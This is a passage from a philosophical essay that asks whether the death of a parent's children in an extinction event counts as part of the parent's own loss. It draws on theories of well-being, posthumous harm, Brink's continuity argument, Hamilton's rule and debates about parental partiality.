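Accepting Epicurus's view of death wouldn't help defend the gamble on a longer life. If missing thirty years isn't bad for the mother, missing several centuries isn't either, so she has no selfish reason to run a risk to gain them.

If her lost years do count, the theories of well-being agree about an ordinary death but disagree about the other cases. The table shows what the mother herself loses in each case, compared with a life in which all three reach old age.

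| Theory of well-being | Ordinary death | Sudden catastrophe | Bereavement | Later disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Her thirty years | Her thirty years | Happiness, through grief and the children's absence | Her thirty years |
| Desire theory that counts every desire | Her thirty years | Her thirty years, and her wish that the children live long lives | That wish, and happiness | Her thirty years, and part of that wish |
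| Success Theory | Her thirty years | Her thirty years, and success as a parent if she helped cause the deaths | Whatever the deaths spoil in her own life, and success as a parent if she helped cause them | Same as in the sudden catastrophe |
| Only desires that require her to exist (Overvold) | Her thirty years | Her thirty years | Happiness, and the years of raising the children | Her thirty years |
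| Objective list that includes raising children | Her thirty years | Her thirty years | The years of raising the children | Her thirty years |
| Objective list that also includes the children's welfare | Her thirty years | Her thirty years, and the children's welfare | The years of raising the children, and their welfare | Her thirty years, and part of the children's welfare |

### Nobody left to grieve

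The hedonist's answer, which most people find surprising, implies that a sudden catastrophe is no worse for the mother than a heart attack that kills only her, because she isn't alive to grieve for her children or miss their company. *Long-Term Effects of Losing a Spouse or Child* (Lehman, Wortman and Williams, 1987) compared 41 parents who had lost a child in a road crash with 41 matched controls, but a sudden extinction would leave no bereaved parents.

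The losses don't simply add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the mother has 30 good years left, each worth 1 unit to her, and grief would halve the value of every year she lived after losing her children. According to hedonism, she loses 30 units if she alone dies, and 15 if her children die and she lives on. In the sudden catastrophe she loses 30 units, not 45, because she doesn't live through any years of grief. If grief would make those years worse than nothing, hedonism implies that she is better off dying with her children than outliving them.

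Now suppose that her children's long lives are also worth 20 units to her directly, because she wants them to live or because their welfare is on the list of things that are good for her. She still loses 30 units in an ordinary death, but she now loses 50 in the sudden catastrophe and 35 in bereavement. She loses somewhat less than 50 in the later disaster, since her children get twenty of the years she wanted for them. On these theories, she loses the extra 20 units in extinction but not in an ordinary death, even if everyone dies quickly.

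Suppose a shelter has room for two children and no adults. Minutes before a catastrophe that will kill her, the mother can send her son and daughter there, and they will live long lives. If their lives are part of her own good, sending them saves her the extra 20 units. A hedonist has to say that it benefits her only by making her last few minutes calmer.

A slow catastrophe is different because parents may watch it happen. If a disease killed everyone over the course of a month, a mother might nurse one child, bury the other and then fall ill herself. A hedonist counts all of this as part of her loss. But her suffering lasts a month, whereas a bereaved parent may grieve for decades. Even if each day were bad enough to cancel out twenty good ones, the month would cancel out 600 good days, which is less than two years, and she loses thirty years by dying. So according to hedonism, even a slow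 extinction is not much worse for her than an ordinary death, unless it lasts for years.

We can also count the children's deaths as a loss to the mother without counting every wish she has. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) mentions the idea that people's lives go better when they achieve their *aims*, meaning things they have done something to bring about. Parfit only wished the sick stranger well, so the stranger's recovery wasn't one of his aims. The mother has spent twelve years feeding, teaching and vaccinating her children so that they would become healthy adults. Extinction defeats that aim, whoever caused it, so more of what happens to children counts as a parent's loss on this view than on the Success Theory. Her efforts weren't wasted, because the children had happy childhoods. But if she alone had died, somebody else could have finished bringing them up and achieved her aim.

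### Can anything be bad for the dead?

Aristotle reported a popular belief that what happens to a man's children can still be good or bad for him after he dies. The objection, which Heathwood calls the Problem of the Missing Subject, is that a loss seems to need someone to suffer it. The mother no longer exists when the later disaster happens, and in the sudden catastrophe she is dead throughout the seventy years her son would have had.

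The main argument on Aristotle's side begins with losses that living people never notice. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and whose acquaintances despise him but are polite to his face. If this is bad for him even though he never finds out, then something can be bad for us without affecting our experience. Events after our death may therefore be bad for us too.

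Parfit imagines that his children's lives go wrong because of his own mistakes, but only after he is dead. If asked, he would have said he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he was a successful parent. Some Success Theorists think such a failure makes life worse for an exiled father who never hears about it, but not for a dead one. Parfit thinks they have no good reason for this distinction, because death only ensures that the father will never know.

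George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg said that the person harmed is the one who was once alive, in reply to the objection that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Feinberg had earlier suggested that the harm falls on the dead person's interests, but according to Heathwood he gave up this view because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, describes Pitcher's example of the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Pitcher supposes that an inherited condition made this early death inevitable, and that Berkeley died first without knowing. Even so, Berkeley spent his last years as the father of a boy who was going to die young, and Pitcher thinks this was a misfortune for him while he was alive.

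Pitcher denies that William's death would have to change the past. He compares it to the world being destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, which would make it true, even during Reagan's term, that Reagan was the next-to-last president. In the same way, if a catastrophe kills everyone in 2050, a mother who died in 2040 already had children with only ten years left to live.

Hauskeller objects that this treats the future as settled. If the catastrophe might still not happen, it isn't yet true that the children will die in it, and their later deaths could make their mother's life worse only by changing the past. Heathwood is not troubled by this. If Mia announces that today's cigarette is her last and then smokes another five years later, she makes her announcement false without causing anything to happen in the past. Someone who thinks the future is open can say that the mother's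 wish counts as frustrated only once her children die.

Hauskeller also objects that, on Pitcher's view, nobody's life is ever complete. Suppose an author cares above all about lasting fame. Someone destroys her great book soon after she dies, someone else finds a copy two hundred years later, and a thousand years after that everyone has forgotten it. Her life would turn out to be bad, then good, then bad again. This objection seems stronger, but it has less force for parents than for authors, because a wish for lasting fame may never be settled, while a mother's wish that her children live long and happy lives is settled within about a century.

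Hauskeller thinks we can wrong the dead but not harm them. He compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can do when they no longer exist, and harming them to kicking them, which we can't. On this view, whoever recklessly caused extinction may have wronged the mother, but her children's deaths did not harm her. However, he also thinks that a wife who cheats on her husband wrongs him but doesn't harm him if he never finds out. So his disagreement with Pitcher is not only about death, and readers who think Nagel's betrayed man is unfortunate will probably reject his view. Whether "harm" is the right word may not matter. Heathwood explains that Fred Feldman suspected only existing people can be harmed, but thought later events might still be *bad for* the dead, which is enough for a selfish calculation.

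Pitcher's definition of harm is probably too broad. He says that something harms people when it is contrary to their important desires or interests. A critic in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* calls this definition "false and useless". It has the same problem with strangers as the Unrestricted Theory, but a narrower definition could still place the harm of losing a child within the parent's lifetime.

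A more serious difficulty is that the dead no longer want anything. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. If the son no longer cares by then, missing the ride doesn't seem bad for him. One could reply that a mother wants her children to live whether or not she goes on wanting it. Heathwood shows that this reply isn't enough, because the boy might insist that he wants the ride even if he later changes his mind, and we would still ignore him. Perhaps we ignore him because the grown man has his own wishes about how to spend the day. That reason wouldn't apply to a dead mother, who has no later wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones.

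If a catastrophe kills a mother and her children within a second of each other, it is hard to believe that the order of their deaths determines whether she suffers an enormous loss. Yet on the view that living people can suffer losses without noticing them but nothing after death is bad for anyone, she suffers that loss only if the children die first. It seems more consistent either to count the children's deaths as part of her loss whatever the order, or to say, with the hedonist, that they add nothing to it in either case.

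### Grandchildren, living and unborn

A living grandchild is a particular person whom a grandparent can love, so the comparison works much as it does for children. If a catastrophe kills a man of seventy-five and his four-year-old granddaughter, a hedonist counts only his few remaining years as his loss. On a theory that treats her life as part of his good, he can lose much more. The Success Theory is less likely to add to his loss, because grandparents usually have less influence than parents on how a child turns out, though some raise their grandchildren themselves.

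Unborn grandchildren are different. The mother of a ten-year-old and a twelve-year-old can't yet love a grandchild who might be born in twenty years, because there is no particular child to love. If extinction comes first, that grandchild is never born, rather than killed. *Person-affecting views*, which count only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, leave such a grandchild out. But the mother does exist, and she may badly want to become a grandmother, a wish that extinction would leave unfulfilled.

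A parent may want to hold a grandchild and read to it, which she has to be alive to do. She may also want her children to have children of their own, whether or not she is there to meet them. An ordinary death at fifty would end only the first hope, while extinction would end both, so the loss of the second is all that extinction adds. Overvold's restriction excludes the second hope from her self-interest because it could come true without her. The Success Theory probably excludes it too, since becoming a grandmother after her death would change what is true of her without changing anything in her life.

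The second hope may also depend on what her children want. Many parents would like grandchildren only if their children would like to be parents. Heathwood gives the example of wanting to go for a walk later, but only if one still feels like it then. Someone who no longer feels like it loses nothing by staying at home. Similarly, if neither child would have wanted to become a parent, extinction hasn't frustrated their mother's wish. At ten and twelve, they are too young for anyone to know whether they would have, so she has lost the chance of a grandchild.

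It is also unclear how bad it is to miss out on something one never had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people would have better lives if they were geniuses, but that not being a genius doesn't seem to harm them, whereas being unable to see clearly does. One explanation it considers is that missing out on a good thing harms us only if we had a reasonable chance of getting it. A mother of two has a much better chance of having grandchildren than most people have of being geniuses, so she can count never having them as a loss, but a far smaller one than losing the son and daughter she already has.

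## Is a child in some sense part of the parent's self?

The theories of well-being disagree about whether a child's death is a loss to the parent, but they all treat parent and child as separate people. If a child is partly the same person as the parent, or near enough, even a hedonist has to count the child's lost happiness among the parent's losses, just as a hedonist counts the parent's own happiness next year. A selfish developer who left their children out of the calculation would then be making the same kind of mistake as someone who saves nothing for old age.

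### Aristotle's other selves

The best-known statement of this idea is in Book 8 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which describes children as "a sort of other selves" whom parents love as themselves. Part of his argument is that a product belongs to its producer, as a tooth or a hair belongs to the person who grew it, but the producer belongs to the product less, or not at all. He adds that parents love their children from birth, while children need time to develop enough understanding to love their parents.

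Aristotle's claim that children are other selves because they are separate can be read in two ways. The translation in *Nicomachean Ethics.8.12* has "other because separate", but a note offers an alternative in which the child is a second self produced by separation from the parent. Neither reading shows that what is good for the child is good for the parent, and Aristotle's comparison of a child to a tooth doesn't show this either. Losing a tooth is bad for me because I need it to chew, but once a dentist has pulled it, I have no stake in what happens to it. A tooth also has no good of its own, so the comparison can't show whether one person's good can be part of another's.

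Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle meant by "other self", a phrase he also uses of friends. Millgram (1987), in *Aristotle on Making Other Selves*, argues that Aristotle thinks we literally make our friends, which would bring friendship closer to parenthood. *Aristotle on Other-Selfhood and Reciprocal Shaping* argues that virtuous friends form each other's characters, and that each friend's flourishing becomes part of the other's. Jennifer Whiting points out that Aristotle uses mothers as his example of caring about someone for that person's own sake. He mentions mothers who give up their children for others to raise and are content to see them doing well, even though the children don't know them. A mother can want this for her child without thinking of the child as herself.

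Some modern philosophers have also described children as part of the parent's self. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Our Children, Our Selves* quotes Robert Nozick, who wrote that children "form part of a wider identity you have", and Charles Fried, who called them "extensions of the self". The essay describes children as "self-like" and argues that this would explain why parents love their children before knowing anything about them, rarely stop, and come to share their enthusiasms. But loving a child in much the same way as oneself doesn't make the child part of oneself. As Whiting observes, people can count the interests of a dog or a local team among their own without supposing that it is part of them.

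### Brink's argument from continuity

The philosopher David Brink makes a more careful argument, based partly on the work of the nineteenth-century British philosopher T. H. Green. *Self-Love and Altruism* (Brink 1997) begins with the worry that morality may have no rational authority, especially for people who think that being rational means being prudent. But if other people's good is partly one's own, a prudent person has a reason to care about them.

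Green argued that people have reason to see their own interests as extended by larger projects they share with others, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*, an entry Brink wrote. Raising a child looks like such a project. Brink adds an account of why we care about our own futures, and for a parent the argument runs as follows:

1. I have a special reason to care about the person who will wake up in my bed tomorrow.
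2. What justifies this concern is psychological continuity. That person will have my memories, beliefs and values, and will carry out my plans.
3. Continuity comes in degrees, and a weaker form of it connects different people who influence each other.
4. Parents pass on beliefs, values and traits to their children.
5. So a weaker form of the reason I have to care about my own future applies to my child.

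The second step conflicts with a common view about personal identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes it as the view that I am justified in special concern for a future person only if that person will be me. In *First, Second, and Other Selves*, a review of Whiting's collected essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brink answers this view with an imaginary case called fission. Someone transfers Tom's whole psychology to two people, Dick and Harry. Tom can't be both, because one person can't be two, so he doesn't literally survive. But Dick and Harry both remember his childhood, love his wife and mean to finish his book. Brink thinks Tom's interests continue in their lives even though Tom doesn't.

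The third step assumes that personal identity consists of continuities that can be stronger or weaker. Parfit (1973) compares people to nations. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest weakened the continuities of English life, there is no further fact to discover about whether the old nation survived. Brink says that friends and loved ones who talk, share experiences and influence each other are connected in the same way as the stages of one person's life, though less strongly. In his view, this connection extends a person's interests but not her life.

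If Brink is right, a parent would lose something in extinction that she wouldn't lose in an ordinary death. A mother who dies at fifty leaves behind a son and daughter who carry on some of her beliefs and values, and her interests continue in their lives, a little as Tom's do in Dick's and Harry's. If her children die with her, her interests no longer continue in this way.

The argument may also make the gamble on a longer life less attractive. Parfit distinguishes *connectedness*, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience, from *continuity*, meaning overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At four hundred, the mother might remember almost nothing of her life at fifty and have different values. If concern depends on direct links, she has less reason at fifty to care about her later self, and perhaps more reason to care about her daughter. If chains are enough, she still has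 full reason to care about her later centuries. But by Parfit's definition, each link in a chain needs at least half as many direct connections as normally hold in a person's life from one day to the next, and no child is connected to a parent that closely. So a parent who counts the child because of direct links should also discount the distant centuries that make the gamble tempting.

### How much of the parent is in the child?

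In fission the connection is as strong as it could be, so we can learn little from it about weak connections. Tomorrow the mother will remember today's quarrel, feel embarrassed about it and post the letter she has just written. Her twelve-year-old daughter has her accent, her recipe for soup and her distrust of banks, but none of her memories. Suppose the mother's connection to her daughter is a twentieth as strong as her connection to her own future. The daughter's remaining sixty-eight years would then count as 3.4 years of the mother's own. The fraction is invented, but most parents would think the answer far too low. Even if Brink's argument works, it seems to justify only a small part of the concern that parents feel.

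The argument also applies to people other than children. A teacher may pass on more to a favourite pupil than an absent father passes on to his son, and a couple married for forty years share far more memories with each other than with their children. Brink can welcome this, because he wants to show that prudence gives us reasons to care about others generally. Green went further and held that one person's good never conflicts with another's. Brink doubts that, and thinks it more plausible that people's goods overlap without fully coinciding. If a mother and son both need the only dose of a medicine, their interests do seem to conflict. But the argument includes too many people to explain why children in particular belong in a selfish calculation, since it would also give a novelist who had shaped the values of a million readers a small selfish stake in each of them.

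Newborns pose the opposite problem for the view that children are part of a parent's self because they share the parent's beliefs and values. Parents love their children from birth, as Aristotle noticed, but a week-old baby has no beliefs or values to share. The parents' later influence doesn't solve the problem, because if the catastrophe comes tonight, they will never have it. On this view, the death of a baby who would have lived another eighty years adds almost nothing to the parent's own loss, while the death of a forty-year-old son who has taken over the family business adds a good deal.

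The argument also seems to make a child's value depend on resemblance to the parent. If continuity is what counts, a mother has a larger selfish stake in the survival of a daughter who shares her religion, profession and sense of humour than in that of a daughter who has rejected all three. According to David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect*, Parfit gave more weight to connections that involve a person's distinctive features, or those the person values in themselves. That would make the problem worse, because a mother who was proudest of her faith would lose much of her stake in a daughter who stopped believing.

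Whiting's related objection is that treating loved ones as extensions of oneself encourages a "colonial" attitude towards them. In one of her examples, a stockbroker has a teenage daughter who wants to become a philosopher, but he would benefit if she stayed home to help look after her brother, who has a cognitive disability. To be a good father, he has to set aside what he wants for her and find out what she wants for herself. That would be harder if he saw her life as a continuation of his own.

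The Philosophers' Magazine replies that people don't tyrannise even their own future selves. For example, no reasonable person buys today all the books they will read over the next ten years. Brink also thinks that we can want another person's good for its own sake while seeing it as part of our own. These replies make it plausible that a parent can see a child as something like part of the self without being domineering, but a mother would still have a larger stake in a daughter who takes after her.

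Brink models concern for a friend on concern for one's future self, and Whiting would reverse this. Caring about someone is part of what makes that person a friend, and she thinks that caring about one's own future is likewise part of what connects the stages of a life. Her view fits the case of a newborn better, because the parents care first, and years of looking after the child produce the shared habits and memories. But if the concern creates the connection, the connection can't justify the concern in the first place. A father who never cared about his children would have little connection with them that could give him a reason to start.

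Whiting also thinks that the best kind of love responds to the other person's character. Brink objects that this doesn't explain why we shouldn't "trade up" from a good friend to an even better stranger. The objection seems stronger for parents, who would be horrified by an offer to exchange their son for a kinder boy. As a compromise, Brink suggests that a shared history justifies special concern for someone even though that person isn't oneself. He calls this concern "quasi-prudence" because he defines prudence there as concern that presupposes personal identity.

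On that definition, a parent who ignores their children can still be perfectly prudent. A critic could call it arbitrary to care about continuity only within a single life, and it would certainly be odd for Tom not to care what happened to Dick and Harry. But a child is far less connected to a parent than Dick is to Tom, so treating the two cases differently no longer looks arbitrary.

### Two people as one "we"

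Love might join two people even if they aren't alike. Nozick, quoted in Kisolo-Ssonko's *Love, Plural Subjects & Normative Constraint*, says that romantic lovers feel they have united to form a new entity, "a we". *The Metaphysics of Love* (Heaton and Roige Mas, 2014) summarises this view as saying that the couple's well-being, moods and decisions become bound together. Some of this applies to parents too, whose happiness often depends on how their children are doing. But a toddler can't take part in joint decisions, and a parent who has decided something for a child shouldn't pretend that they decided it together.

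*Personal Love and Intimacy* reports Alan Soble's objection that a shared identity can't account for the concern for another person that love requires. If a father's good and his son's are one and the same, feeding the boy is just a way of feeding himself. It is also hard to say what a mother sacrifices when she dies for her child, which was Overvold's problem for desire theories. Kisolo-Ssonko prefers an account on which lovers' wills become entangled by degrees and don't merge completely. That leaves two people who can care about each other, but it doesn't answer the original question of how much of the child's good belongs to the parent.

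Even a complete union wouldn't settle what is good for the parent. Suppose the mother has thirty years left to live and her ten-year-old son has seventy. If she dies saving him, they keep seventy years between them, and if she lets him die, they keep thirty. Her death is therefore the better outcome for *them*, but it doesn't follow that it is better for *her*, any more than a soldier benefits from dying in a battle that his regiment wins.

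The philosopher Harry Frankfurt makes a similar claim without Nozick's "we". He thinks that all lovers identify with those they love and take their interests as their own, and that parents continue to experience a child as in some way part of themselves. Whiting asks what "identify" means here. If it means only that parents count the child's interests among their own, it describes how much they care and leaves open whether the child is part of them. If it means that the child is part of the parent, or that the parent must believe so, it is implausible that love requires identification. Adoptive parents and step-parents can put children first without being biologically related to them.

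Frankfurt's own example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia for his army's expedition to Troy. Frankfurt thinks Agamemnon destroyed himself, because his love for his daughter and his love for his army both made him who he was. A developer who gambled with their children's lives for a project they also loved might be in the same position. But Agamemnon destroyed himself by betraying his daughter, and he would not have suffered the same inner ruin if she had died of a fever. Whiting contrasts him with Sethe, in Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, who kills her daughter to save her from a return to slavery. Sethe has nothing comparable to gain, and Whiting thinks it more natural to say that she acts for her daughter's sake than that she is preserving herself.

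### Why shared genes don't settle it

People sometimes say that a child is half of them, because a child inherits half of each parent's genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene that makes animals help their relatives will spread. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule says that it spreads when

*rB* > *C*

*C* is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative can expect to have as a result. The relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene. For a parent and child, *r* is 0.5, so the child has to gain more than twice as many expected offspring as the parent loses.

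Suppose a mother gives her son some of her food during a famine. Going hungry reduces her future offspring by 0.3 on average, and the food increases his by 0.8 on average. Their relatedness is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so a gene that inclines mothers to share will spread. If the food gave him only 0.5 more offspring, the product would be 0.25, and the gene would tend to disappear. Over many generations, this process can produce parents who love their children and take risks for them.

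But *B* and *C* count offspring, not happiness, fulfilled desires or years of life. A fifty-year-old mother probably can't have more children. If she gave up her remaining thirty years, she would lose a great deal on any of the theories of well-being but very little in Hamilton's sense, apart from the help she could have given her children and grandchildren. An anonymous sperm donor with forty children he will never meet has done extremely well by Hamilton's measure, even if his life is miserable.

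Genetic relatedness is also a poor guide to whose lives are part of one's own good. Full siblings have an average relatedness of 0.5, the same as a parent and child, so a brother would be as much a part of me as a daughter. Identical twins have a relatedness of 1, but it is still bad for me to die if my twin survives. An adopted child usually has a relatedness of about 0 to an adoptive parent, and it would be absurd to conclude that an adoptive mother has less at stake than a biological one.

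None of this shows that parental love isn't prudential. Frankfurt traces both parental love and self-love to natural selection, and our fear of our own deaths presumably evolved too. Hamilton's rule can explain why parents care about their children, but we can't use it to work out whether a child's survival is good for the parent.

### AI systems as descendants

Some writers on AI describe machines as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has suggested that we could regard AI systems as our offspring. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his 2017 post "The Merge" that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. If a parent's stake could pass to these descendants, extinction might seem a smaller loss. Hamilton's rule doesn't support this idea, because the machines inherit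 no genes. Brink's argument supports it slightly more, since a system trained on human writing may take on human beliefs and values. But it would take them from millions of people, so any one parent's share would be minute, and a system that killed everyone would presumably lack the values that parents most wanted to pass on. Nozick's "we" requires a bond that hardly any parent has with such a system. If Whiting is right about love, someone could admire a machine's character and want it to flourish for its own sake, but that wouldn't make its flourishing part of their own good. Even a parent who regarded a machine as their child would lose the children they already had, and parents don't usually think that a new child makes up for the death of another.

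## If care for one's child is not self-interest, is it morality?

A mother may protect her son simply because she cares about him, without supposing that he is part of her or that her own life goes better if he survives. That makes her concern moral in the broad sense. But it is also extremely selective, and people don't usually admire someone's morals for caring about one of the world's two billion children.

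Suppose a fifty-year-old mother has one child, a healthy ten-year-old boy, and the gamble on a longer life is good for her apart from its effect on him. She refuses it only because she won't risk his life. If she had no children, she would accept it despite the danger to eight billion strangers. If his life isn't part of her own good, her refusal is a real sacrifice, but it is harder to say whether she deserves moral credit for it.

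### Altruism that starts from oneself

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called this kind of concern *self-referential altruism*. The mother's concern is altruistic because she wants her son to live for his own sake. It is self-referential because its strength depends on his relation to her. She would do much less for the boy next door, even if he were just as lovable.

Broad (1971), in *Self and others*, thinks ordinary morality is mostly like this, since it includes special obligations to one's family and country. He contrasts it with Ethical Neutralism, the view that nobody's good is objectively more important than anybody else's and that our duty is to aim at the greatest total good. By everyday standards, then, the mother's concern for her son is moral concern. She still falls short of those standards, because most people think we also owe something to strangers, though less.

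Henry Sidgwick, who taught at Cambridge a generation earlier, left less room for the family. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) examines three ways of deciding what to do. An egoist pursues their own good, an impartialist pursues everyone's, and an intuitionist follows rules that seem self-evident, such as keeping promises. Skorupski points out in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick thinks only egoism and impartialism are based on practical reason. Sidgwick concluded that these two form a "dualism", meaning that when one's own good conflicts with the general good, there is a valid reason to pursue each, and reason can't settle which should win.

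The mother's refusal is hard to place in this scheme. A parent's duty to care for their own child sounds like one of the intuitionist's rules, but Sidgwick doesn't treat those rules as a third fundamental source of reasons. So she would have to defend her refusal as an egoist or an impartialist.

As an egoist, she could cite the concluding chapter of *Methods of Ethics*, which describes what selfish people miss, including the "peculiar rich sweetness" of doing things for those we love. That is a good reason to become a devoted mother, but it can't justify refusing a gamble that would be better for her on balance. As an impartialist, she would have to count her son as one person among eight billion, but she didn't think about the others at all. Her actual reason was that he is her son. Neither half of the dualism includes that reason, so either it is less basic than it seems to her or Sidgwick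 left something out.

### What could justify favouring one's own child?

Few people doubt that parents may favour their own children to some extent. In *Children, Partiality, and Equality*, O'Brien (2022) says this seems to be a fixed point of common-sense morality, but finds it hard to reconcile with principles of justice that seem to require impartial concern. *Parental partiality and the intergenerational transmission of advantage* (2015) says that most people think such favouritism is permissible or even obligatory, although it can give those children an unfair advantage.

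Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, distinguishes three explanations of why we may favour people who are close to us. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates them with two burning houses, your parents in one and two strangers in the other. You can save the people in only one house, and you choose your parents. You could justify this by saying "They are *my* parents", which emphasises their place in your life. You could also say "They are my *parents*", which emphasises the relationship, or "They are Mike and Jean", which emphasises them as individuals.

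The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who has written about parents and children, emphasises the relationship between them. The relationship explains why the mother has a reason to protect her son that his dentist doesn't have, and why she *owes* him this protection. If she risked his life for the sake of her own, he could complain that his mother had wronged him, which he couldn't say of a reckless stranger. A father who feels nothing for his children owes them the same care, so this account, unlike an appeal to love, gives a critic grounds to object if he neglects them.

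But not every relationship has this effect, so we also need to know why some do. Kolodny has appealed to the history that two people share. Two men who spent years robbing houses together share plenty of history, but it is hard to believe that this gives either a duty to put the other before an innocent stranger. A newborn and its parents have almost no shared history, yet their claim on each other seems as strong as any. Shared history may pick out many of the right relationships, but it doesn't explain what makes them special.

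Bernard Williams thought that some projects and attachments are so central to a person's life that they give that person a reason to go on living. He thought it unreasonable to demand, on moral grounds, that people give these up whenever doing so would be slightly better for the world, because they would lose what makes them care about having a future. On this view, if the mother's life revolves around her son, she is allowed to put him first.

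This account explains why impartial morality can be too demanding, but it gives the wrong justification for partiality. It seems to make the son's life count because of its role in his mother's, when she would say it counts because he is a ten-year-old boy who wants to grow up. It also protects too many commitments. An engineer may be as devoted to building superintelligence as the mother is to her son, and may find it just as hard to imagine life without it. If depth of commitment justifies partiality, the engineer can claim the same justification for putting that project first.

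Keller prefers the third explanation because he thinks the others misdescribe what it is like to act well towards someone we love. In the house fire, you are thinking about Mike and Jean, and barely about your commitments or parenthood. He thinks the reason to save them comes from their value as individuals. The obvious difficulty is that the strangers in the other house are also individuals and may be just as valuable.

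Part of Keller's answer is that a relationship helps us see someone's value more clearly. He also thinks that partiality is itself good for the person who receives it. A child needs somebody who will put them first, and a thousand strangers who each care a little can't replace that. Keller calls goods of this kind "special goods". They explain how a child's value can give a parent reasons to do things for the child that it doesn't give other people.

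The reviewer of *Partiality* in *Metapsychology* was unconvinced, and the answer does seem to fit bedtime stories better than rescues. A story from his mother may be worth more to a boy than the same story from a stranger, but being carried out of a burning house is worth the same to him whoever carries him. The mother who refuses the gamble gives her son both kinds of good. Only she can give him a parent who won't trade his life for hers, but staying alive would be equally good for him if a stranger had refused on his behalf.

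### Favouring one's children because it works

Impartialists can approve of nearly everything that ordinary parents do without accepting any of these explanations. Sidgwick observed that most people don't have the power or knowledge to do much good to more than a few others, so it is better on the whole if they direct their benevolence mainly at those few. A father knows which foods make his daughter ill and which lies she tells when she is frightened. If he divided his evenings equally among all the children in the city, each would get too little of his time to benefit. On this view, parents should favour their own children because children do better when each has someone devoted to them.

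Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, discusses Williams's objection to this kind of justification. A man sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one of them. Williams hoped that the man's motive, fully spelled out, would be that she is his wife. If he also reasons that husbands in such situations may save their wives, he has had "one thought too many". A mother who pulled her son from a river because she believed that parental devotion had good effects would likewise be slightly chilling.

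The impartialist can reply that the mother doesn't need to think about good effects while she is in the water. We can judge whether it is good for parents to love their children without expecting parents to love them *because* it is good. This answers the objection that a mother who thought about good effects would be chilling, but some people will still feel that the boy's claim on her doesn't depend on how well families work as a system of childcare.

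The impartialist's efficiency argument for favouring one's own children mostly fails in the gamble on a longer life. A mother's knowledge of her son doesn't help her estimate the risk of extinction, and her choice affects every other child as much as it affects him. If the gamble is bad for people overall, she was right to refuse it, but only by luck, because she didn't consider them. If it is good overall, she was wrong, because many people who could have lived will die for her son's sake.

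Most parents will find this absurd. Broad suggested that their conviction might have a historical explanation that doesn't depend on its being true. A society whose members are willing to make sacrifices for the group, or for smaller groups within it, will tend to flourish and to defeat societies of egoists. It will probably also defeat a society whose members would sacrifice themselves as readily for foreigners as for each other. After a long period of conflict, the surviving societies will be those that teach limited altruism, which will seem true to nearly everyone who grows up in them, even if Neutralism is correct.

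This explains patriotism better than it explains parental love, which Hamilton's rule can explain without appealing to competition between societies. Our fear of death presumably evolved too, but few people give it up for that reason. Broad concludes only that common sense's rejection of Neutralism is not a conclusive objection to it. That seems right, and it leaves the parent's conviction about as well supported as it was before.

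### Reasons of love

Susan Wolf thinks the choice between self-interest and morality is a false one. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), she describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume for Halloween. She does it out of love, and doesn't believe that it is better for her than sleeping, that she has a duty to do it, or that it is the best thing she could do for the world. She thinks Sidgwick's dualism has no place for love as a reason.

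Wolf's other examples of acting for reasons of love include visiting her brother in hospital and practising the cello for hours. Such reasons differ from reasons of self-interest because they come from the value of something outside oneself. She connects them with *meaning*, which she thinks a life can have or lack whether or not it is happy or moral. Meaning arises, she writes, when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Someone who loves doing crosswords all day doesn't meet this condition, because crosswords don't deserve that much devotion.

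Wolf's view fits the mother who refuses the gamble very well, because she wasn't pursuing her own good or thinking about what she owed to anybody. But Wolf also believes we have good reason to want meaning for ourselves, so a defender of wide self-interest could count meaning as good for a person and say that the mother would have made her own life worse by betraying her son. Wolf can reply, much as Butler would, that she sews the costume so that her daughter will have good wings, not for the meaning it brings her.

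The disagreement is partly verbal. Wolf associates morality with duty and impersonal reasons, but in a broader sense of "moral", sewing the costume is moral. It is more than verbal in the case of parents who don't love their children. If the mother's only reason is love, an indifferent father in her position may have no such reason. Most of us think he owes his son protection whatever he feels, though few would say he owes him a costume with good wings. So parents seem to have reasons of both love and duty to keep their children alive.

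Frankfurt also uses the phrase "reasons of love", but disagrees with Wolf about where the reasons come from. He says his children are precious to him because he loves them, and that his love is not a response to any value he has noticed in them. He loved them before he knew much about them, and suspects he would go on loving them if they turned out "ferociously wicked". Loving someone includes treating that person's needs as reasons for action, so a man who loves a drowning woman needs no further reason to save her.

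Frankfurt therefore thinks that Williams's example focuses too much on the marriage, which matters much less than whether the man loves his wife. He might detest her, since she has tried several times to murder him, or the marriage might have been a formality thirty years ago. If he does love her, Frankfurt thinks he should just jump in without any thought at all, even "it's my wife."

According to Metapsychology's review of Frankfurt's 2004 book *The Reasons of Love*, he denies that moral ideals are overriding. He thinks morality gives "at most only a severely limited and insufficient answer" to the question of how to live. This puts love outside morality, but he doesn't put it wholly outside self-interest. In his lecture he says that his life improved significantly when he began to love his children, and that a lover benefits when the loved one flourishes. But he says we get the benefit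 of loving only if we care about the other person selflessly, so that "for the lover self-interest and selflessness coincide".

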